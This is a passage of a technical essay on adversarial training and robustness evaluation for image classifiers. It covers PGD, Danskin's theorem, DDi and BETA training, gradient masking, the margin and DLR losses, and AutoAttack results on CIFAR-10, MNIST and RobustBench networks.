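Near ties are probably common. Mądry and colleagues found many separate local maxima with similar losses around the same image. Cevher, in the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, also reported that perturbations from different starts stay far apart but have similar losses. But near ties are harmless when the weight gradients agree, and these measurements do not show how often the gradients conflict.

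### Looking for a direction that lowers every maximum

Danskin's theorem also leads to a better update, a step along −m, where m is the shortest weighted average of the maximisers' gradients. The inner product of m with each maximiser's gradient is at least ‖m‖², so if m is not zero, a small enough step lowers the loss at all of them. In the example, m is (1, 0), halfway between (1, 2) and (1, −2). If m is zero, no direction lowers the loss at every maximiser at a positive rate.

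Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which computes several maximisers and combines their gradients to find a descent direction. DDi needs several perturbations per image instead of one, and the loss can still rise at a maximiser that the attacks miss.

Latorre and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, training with DDi was more stable than training with PGD, and robustness rose faster early on. The networks in this comparison had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's values using their mean and spread across the batch. On networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, PGD training did better, which they said current theory could not explain. Both components violate the theory's assumptions, because ReLU units make the loss non-smooth and batch normalisation makes the loss on one image depend on the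 others in the batch.

Cevher, who co-wrote the DDi paper, says in the lecture notes that the lack of descent "does not seem to matter" in practice. Averaging over a batch may partly explain this. If every image has the same two maximisers as in the example, and PGD finds A on half of them and B on the other half, the average gradient is (1, 0), which gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss on every image.

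DDi has also given misleading results on text. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), film-review classifiers trained with DDi had accuracies of 39% to 67% under four attacks. The classifiers were overconfident, which interfered with the attacks' search for adversarial examples. When the attacks used scores rescaled to more realistic confidence, accuracy fell to between 18% and 32%, about the same as for classifiers trained without adversarial examples. Classifiers trained with PGD did little better in the same test, at 18% to 34%.

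### When PGD misses the maximum

The corollary also assumes that the attack finds a global maximiser of the loss, but PGD may stop at a lower local maximum. Mądry and colleagues respond that we can restrict the ball to a smaller region where PGD's perturbation gives the highest loss. If it is the only maximiser there, a small enough update lowers the worst-case loss within that region. However, a real attacker can use the whole ball, and the update might increase the loss at a higher maximum outside the region.

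*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a suboptimal perturbation can give a weight gradient of zero, which stops training. For example, suppose the loss is θδ, where the perturbation δ is between −1 and 1 and the current weight θ is 1. The worst perturbation, δ = 1, gives a weight gradient of 1, so training reduces θ, but δ = 0 gives a gradient of zero and leaves θ unchanged.

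Catastrophic overfitting in one-step training shows that a weak attack can do serious harm in practice.

### Kinks in the loss

Danskin's theorem assumes a smooth loss, but ReLU and max-pooling units create kinks where the slope changes abruptly. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will never encounter these kinks because they have measure zero. A randomly chosen point would almost certainly miss them, but an attack searches for points with high loss, and a maximum can lie exactly on a kink.

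Training on a PGD example can raise the worst-case loss even when the perturbation is almost optimal and the maximiser is unique. Suppose the loss is θ − 2|δ − θ|, where θ is a weight, δ is the perturbation, and θ lies within the permitted range of δ. A network can compute this loss with two ReLU units. The loss is highest at δ = θ, where it equals θ, so training should reduce θ. If PGD stops at a δ just below θ, the gradient with respect to θ is −1, so the update increases θ and therefore the worst-case loss. If PGD stops just above θ, the gradient is 3 and the update reduces θ.

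### The falling training loss

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that PGD only approximately maximises the loss and that the loss is not smooth, and relied on experiments to show that training still works. The loss on PGD examples fell steadily as they trained their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and they concluded that they were reliably solving the min-max problem.

The falling curve is good evidence that conflicts between maximisers do not prevent progress. If the updates kept raising the loss at other perturbations that PGD can find, later attacks from new random starts would find them and the curve would not keep falling.

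The curve is weaker evidence about the true worst-case loss, because the loss on PGD examples is only a lower bound on it. A network undergoing catastrophic overfitting also keeps improving against the attack used in training. The argument therefore depends on PGD coming close to the true maximum.

### Models with an exact worst case

In linear models, a formula gives the worst perturbation, so researchers can study the weight updates without any error from the attack. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analysed logistic regression under an ℓ∞ limit. For labels y = ±1 and weights w, the worst-case loss on one example is

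log(1 + exp(−y w · x + ε‖w‖₁))

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This function has a kink wherever a weight is zero. Changing the corresponding feature then has no effect on the loss, so many perturbations tie for the maximum.

Feng and Paudice proved that if a linear model can classify the training data robustly, the worst-case loss approaches zero under any constant learning rate. After t updates, the loss is at most roughly proportional to 1/t. But for any ε below 2 and any sufficiently large number of updates T, they also constructed a dataset on which the loss rises infinitely often. On that dataset, the loss after T updates is still above a positive level that depends only on ε, whatever the constant learning rate.

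The dataset is a single example with one large feature and a huge number of features smaller than ε. The weights on the small features keep jumping across zero, much as b moved away from zero and back in the two-weight model. By contrast, in ordinary logistic regression on separable data, the loss eventually falls at every update.

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) reports a similar difference for least-squares regression under an ℓ₂ limit. No constant learning rate guarantees that stochastic gradient descent always moves closer to the best weights, whereas some constant rates do in ordinary least squares without noise. The worst-case loss is a convex function of the weights in both linear models but not in a neural network, so the convergence guarantee for logistic regression does not carry over to neural networks.

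### Should the attacker and the defender use the same loss?

Reducing the worst-case loss is useful only if it also reduces the number of images an attacker can get misclassified. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that cross-entropy is a suitable loss for the defender to minimize but not for the attacker to maximize, because a high loss does not always mean a wrong prediction.

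Cevher illustrates this with four classes, where the first is the correct class. One perturbation gives the probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0), and another gives (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25). Only the first perturbation fools the model, but its cross-entropy loss is 0.71, compared with 1.35 for the second. An attack that maximises this loss would choose the second and miss the adversarial example.

Robey and colleagues conclude that training on such perturbations does not guarantee any improvement in robustness. That conclusion is too strong if the attack finds the true maximum loss. Every misclassified image has a loss of at least log 2, so the share of images an attacker can get misclassified is at most the average worst-case loss divided by log 2. An average of 0.07 would limit that share to about 10%. The bound becomes useless once the average reaches log 2 (about 0.69), so their objection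 matters most when training leaves the loss high.

They propose that the attacker instead maximise the margin, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. An adversarial example exists if the largest margin over all wrong classes and permitted perturbations is positive, and none exists if it is negative. Their method, Best Targeted Attack (BETA), works as follows:

1. For each wrong class, run an attack that maximises that class's margin.
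2. Keep the perturbation with the largest margin.
3. Update the weights to reduce the cross-entropy at that perturbation.

The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker and the defender optimise different quantities. The margin is still hard to maximise exactly, and a ten-class problem needs nine attacks per image instead of one.

Changing the attacker's loss does not always make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was 46.8% accurate against 30 PGD steps with Carlini and Wagner's margin-based loss, but 45.8% accurate against only 20 steps with cross-entropy.

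Cevher's lecture notes compare the two training methods on CIFAR-10, using both the best network saved during training and the final one:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy, best | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, final | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

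The PGD-trained network lost 6.4 points under PGD-40 between its best and final versions. This is an example of robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines late in training. BETA almost eliminated this decline, but with 10 training steps, the best BETA network was no more robust than the best PGD network, so stopping PGD training at the right time would give much the same robustness with far less computation.

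## Is PGD the strongest attack that uses only gradients?

On networks trained against PGD, stronger attacks usually lower robust accuracy by only a few percentage points more than PGD does, but PGD misses nearly every adversarial example on some other networks.

### The first-order conjecture

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would find significantly higher maxima of the loss than PGD does. If they were right, a network that resisted PGD would resist every first-order attack, so they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary.

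Their main evidence came from five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. On both an ordinary network and a PGD-trained one, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each image until the loss levelled off. For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no outliers.

The runs reached more than one local maximum of the loss. Their final images were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90°. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two final images but stayed well above its value at a random point.

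Mądry and colleagues compared their approach to cryptography, where designers assume an attacker has limited computing time. They limited the attacker to first-order information instead, because first-order methods solve most optimisation problems in machine learning.

### Why similar losses are not enough

Even 100,000 random starts cover little of a ball with 3,072 dimensions. Suppose PGD reaches a much higher maximum only if 17 particular pixel values start on the right side of their clean values. A random start has a 1 in 2¹⁷ = 131,072 chance of meeting this condition, so there is a 47% chance that all 100,000 starts miss the maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist, but argued that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

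That argument assumes that other methods would search much as PGD does. All 100,000 runs used the same update rule, loss and kind of starting point, so they would share any weakness these have. For example, suppose the loss is flat and close to zero in most of the ball but high in one small region. Nearly every run would stay where it started, so the final losses would be almost identical and the final images far apart, as in the experiment, even though those runs had missed the high-loss region. On the networks that Mądry and colleagues studied, the loss did rise before it levelled off, so their runs had made progress. But the example shows that similar final losses do not rule out a different attack finding higher ones.

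The conjecture is also about the value of the loss, while an attacker wants to change the prediction. A first-order attacker can maximize a different loss, and on many networks this makes a large difference to how often the attack succeeds.

### "Any adversary" or a class of adversaries?

In the abstract of their preprint, Mądry and colleagues wrote that their methods specify a guarantee that "would protect against any adversary". In the abstract of the version published in 2018 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, they instead described protection against "a well-defined class of adversaries".

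The broader wording would be accurate if the min-max problem were solved exactly and the resulting loss were low enough. But PGD gives only a lower bound on the highest loss, so a network's success against PGD does not prove that the highest loss is low. The ICLR wording is more accurate, although even protection against all first-order attacks depends on the conjecture.

### How the cross-entropy gradient can vanish

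Gradient masking can occur when the gradient is too small for the computer to represent, points in an unhelpful direction, or changes randomly each time the network runs. Sometimes the attacker's loss causes the masking, and changing the loss fixes it.

A classifier first computes a score zᵢ for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. For an image of class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

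∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + the sum of pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ over the wrong classes

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a score of 120 and the wrong class a score of 0. The wrong class's probability is about e⁻¹²⁰, or 8 × 10⁻⁵³. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to 0 and the correct class's probability to 1. Both terms of the gradient are then zero, so PGD cannot update the input.

Dividing all the network's scores by 10 would not change its predictions. The wrong class's probability would rise to about 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is large enough to give a usable gradient. The original and rescaled networks have the same adversarial examples, but PGD can make progress only on the rescaled one.

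A smaller lead can send the attack in the wrong direction. If the correct class leads by 20, the computer can represent the wrong class's probability, 2 × 10⁻⁹, but still rounds the correct class's probability to 1. The computed gradient then contains only the wrong class's term. Suppose brightening a pixel lowers the correct class's score by 3 and the wrong class's score by 1. Brightening would narrow the lead by 2, but the computed gradient includes only the fall in the wrong class's score, so PGD darkens the pixel.

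Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. With the network's original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD were ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to estimate the network's robustness much more accurately.

### Losses based on the scores

The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced, uses the scores directly:

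margin = (highest wrong score) − z_y

Because this loss does not involve probabilities, high confidence does not flatten it. It still depends on the scale of the scores, so an extreme rescaling could in principle make its gradient vanish too.

Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, named after "logits", the usual term for the scores:

DLR = (highest wrong score − z_y) / (highest score − third-highest score)

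For example, if the scores are (5, 3, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, the margin is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 changes the margin to −200 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.5. For a correctly classified image, the DLR loss is always between −1 and 0.

A targeted version replaces the highest wrong score with the score of a chosen class. It also replaces the third-highest score in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest. Without this second change, the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the chosen class ranked third, because the numerator and denominator would cancel.

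Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The average robust accuracies were:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, α = ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin or DLR loss lowered average accuracy by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while changing from fixed to adaptive steps lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The margin and DLR losses gave similar averages, but on one network accuracy was as much as 21 points higher with the margin loss than with DLR. On networks trained to resist ℓ₂ attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

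### AutoAttack

No single loss or search method works on every network, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** adapts its step size while climbing the usual loss.
- **Auto-PGD with targeted DLR** makes a separate run towards each of nine wrong classes, chosen for their high scores on the clean image.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. It uses gradients to approximate the boundary between the correct class and each of nine wrong classes.
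- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries to the network.

AutoAttack counts an image as an error if any of its four attacks succeeds. The user doesn't have to choose a step size or any other setting.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 points. For the remaining network, the original paper reported a robust accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's, using a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

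The four attacks fail on different networks. The table compares their results on the Atzmon network and three other CIFAR-10 networks, by Mądry, Pang and Xiao and their respective colleagues, with ε at or just below 8/255:

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
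| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The Pang network looks very robust when the attack uses cross-entropy loss, but it has no robustness. The Xiao network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can abruptly change which values it keeps, so following the gradient works poorly and random search works better.

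Using cross-entropy alone would also have ranked the networks badly. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255, the four with the highest accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, led by the Pang network, all had less than 37% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Later attacks on the original networks

Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack their networks in two public challenges. They kept the CIFAR-10 weights secret at first, then released them and opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks in December 2017. The results appear in Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *cifar10 challenge*, and Croce and Hein later tested the same network:

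| Date | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, original paper | PGD with 20 steps | 45.8% |
| 10 December 2017 | PGD with 20 steps | 47.04% |
| 21 August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| 24 August 2018 | PGD with 20 steps and 10 restarts | 45.21% |
| March 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |

The increase from 45.8% to 47.04% is probably due to different weights. The paper's network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, while the challenge's network had 87.14%.

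The conjecture that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only gradients has held up well on the challenge network. From 2017 to 2020, stronger attacks lowered the network's accuracy by 3.0 points, and ten restarts of ordinary PGD account for 1.8 of those points. A single run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy came within 0.7 points of the full AutoAttack result.

PGD did less well on MNIST. *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that one run of 100-step PGD left the network with 92.52% accuracy, and 50 restarts lowered this to 89.62%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered accuracy to 88.25% in January 2020. A month later, PGD with output-diversified starts reached 88.13%, and the best entry, from August 2021, reached 88.00%.

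The result for diversified starts challenges the conjecture more directly, because that attack uses only gradients. It fooled the network on about 150 more of the 10,000 test images than PGD did with 50 uniformly random starts. Square Attack's success is surprising because Mądry and colleagues had expected attacks without gradients to be weaker, since they have less information. But gradients do not help if they are misleading. This network's threshold filters, which also caused PGD to overestimate its ℓ₂ robustness, may partly explain Square Attack's success.

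### How much does PGD miss on modern networks?

Plain PGD often comes close to AutoAttack on networks with useful gradients. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo and colleagues compared PGD with up to 1,000 steps against the AutoAttack results on RobustBench. Robust accuracy under the two attacks differed by at most 1 percentage point on four of five ImageNet models, 3 points on all three CIFAR-10 models, and 7 points on all four CIFAR-100 models.

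The choice of loss can account for most of the remaining gap. On a CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, robust accuracy was 62.01% under 1,000-step PGD and 61.74% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss lowered it to 59.54%, almost the same as AutoAttack's 59.53%.

The results on the Carmon network also help explain why Doldo and colleagues found Auto-PGD much weaker than fixed-step PGD on several models. They measured 69.35% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 7.6 points higher than Croce and Hein did, despite allowing five times as many iterations. This suggests a problem with their Auto-PGD runs, but it does not affect their comparison between PGD and the RobustBench figures.

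The close agreement may not hold for all ImageNet models. Croce and Hein tested an older one on 1,000 images and measured an accuracy of 31.0% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 27.6% under AutoAttack.

Doldo and colleagues' comparison also used models that favour PGD. The models came from RobustBench, which generally accepts only models that have nonzero gradients, give deterministic outputs and do not run an optimisation loop to classify an image. The results are therefore weak evidence of how PGD performs on defences that break these rules.

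### When AutoAttack also overestimates

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th of 99 entries on RobustBench, still with 44.04% robust accuracy. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first, with 73.71%.

MeanSparse, which blocks small variations in that network's internal values, had appeared to raise its robust accuracy to 75.28%, but only because it made the gradient less useful. RobustBench now lists 73.10% as the best known figure, slightly below the original network's. That figure comes from Auto-PGD with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network forwards but replaces the blocking operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

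Three other entries had larger errors:

- A different network with MeanSparse added scored 72.08% under AutoAttack. Auto-PGD with BPDA lowered this to 68.94%.
- A network with a final stage designed to settle into stable states scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adding perturbations computed on the network it was built from lowered this to 64.20%.
- The Xiao network fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the evaluators ran Square Attack with 30 restarts.

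For the other 95 entries, the best known accuracy is within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's. This is reassuring, but perhaps few of those models have faced an attack designed for them.

### Recent defences that disrupt gradients

Some newer defences are designed to make standard attacks unreliable. Wang replaces a network's final layer with one that compares each image's features with a typical example of every class. These typical examples depend partly on the predicted classes of the other images in the batch. If one prediction changes, the typical examples can shift abruptly, which the gradient does not reflect.

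Wang acknowledges that a naive test would give a false sense of security. Wang instead computes perturbations on two substitutes, the original network and a smoother version of the new one, and tries them on the real model. Wang also runs Square Attack directly on the model. In this evaluation, the new layer raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 74.1% to 76.4%.

This is a much better test than PGD alone, but it may still favour the new layer. The attacker can compute perturbations directly on the original network, while its gradient attacks on the new model have to transfer from a substitute. Part of the 2.3-point gain could come from that difference.

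Attacks on randomized defences need another adjustment, because a single gradient may point the wrong way. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and tested nine published results for such defences. In seven of them, robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the published figure.

Habibi and colleagues used this kind of averaging on their randomised CIFAR-10 model. Its accuracy was 76.63% under the randomised version of AutoAttack and 81.81% under Square Attack. They point out that Square Attack would normally lower accuracy more than the gradient attacks if the gradients were masked, so this result suggests that they are not.

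But the transferred perturbations mentioned earlier lowered accuracy to 70.59%, which suggests gradient masking. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may lower it further. Robustness is best judged by the lowest accuracy, since an attacker can choose any method.

### When is PGD alone enough?

PGD alone is enough to show that a network is not robust, because anyone can check the adversarial examples it finds. It also works for monitoring training and for comparing networks of a standard design, if the differences are large.

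On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave accuracies 0.7 to 4.1 points higher than AutoAttack did. An improvement of two or three points measured with PGD is therefore too small to rely on, since it could disappear under a stronger attack.

Before claiming that a new defence works, an evaluator should test it with at least AutoAttack. If the defence adds randomness, discontinuous operations or an unusual output layer, the evaluator should also design an attack around that feature, for example by averaging gradients, using BPDA or transferring perturbations from the undefended network.

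A simple way to detect a failing attack is to raise ε to 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey, and a deterministic network must give them all the same label. With ten equally common classes, worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 10%. If accuracy under PGD stays well above that, the attack is missing adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.
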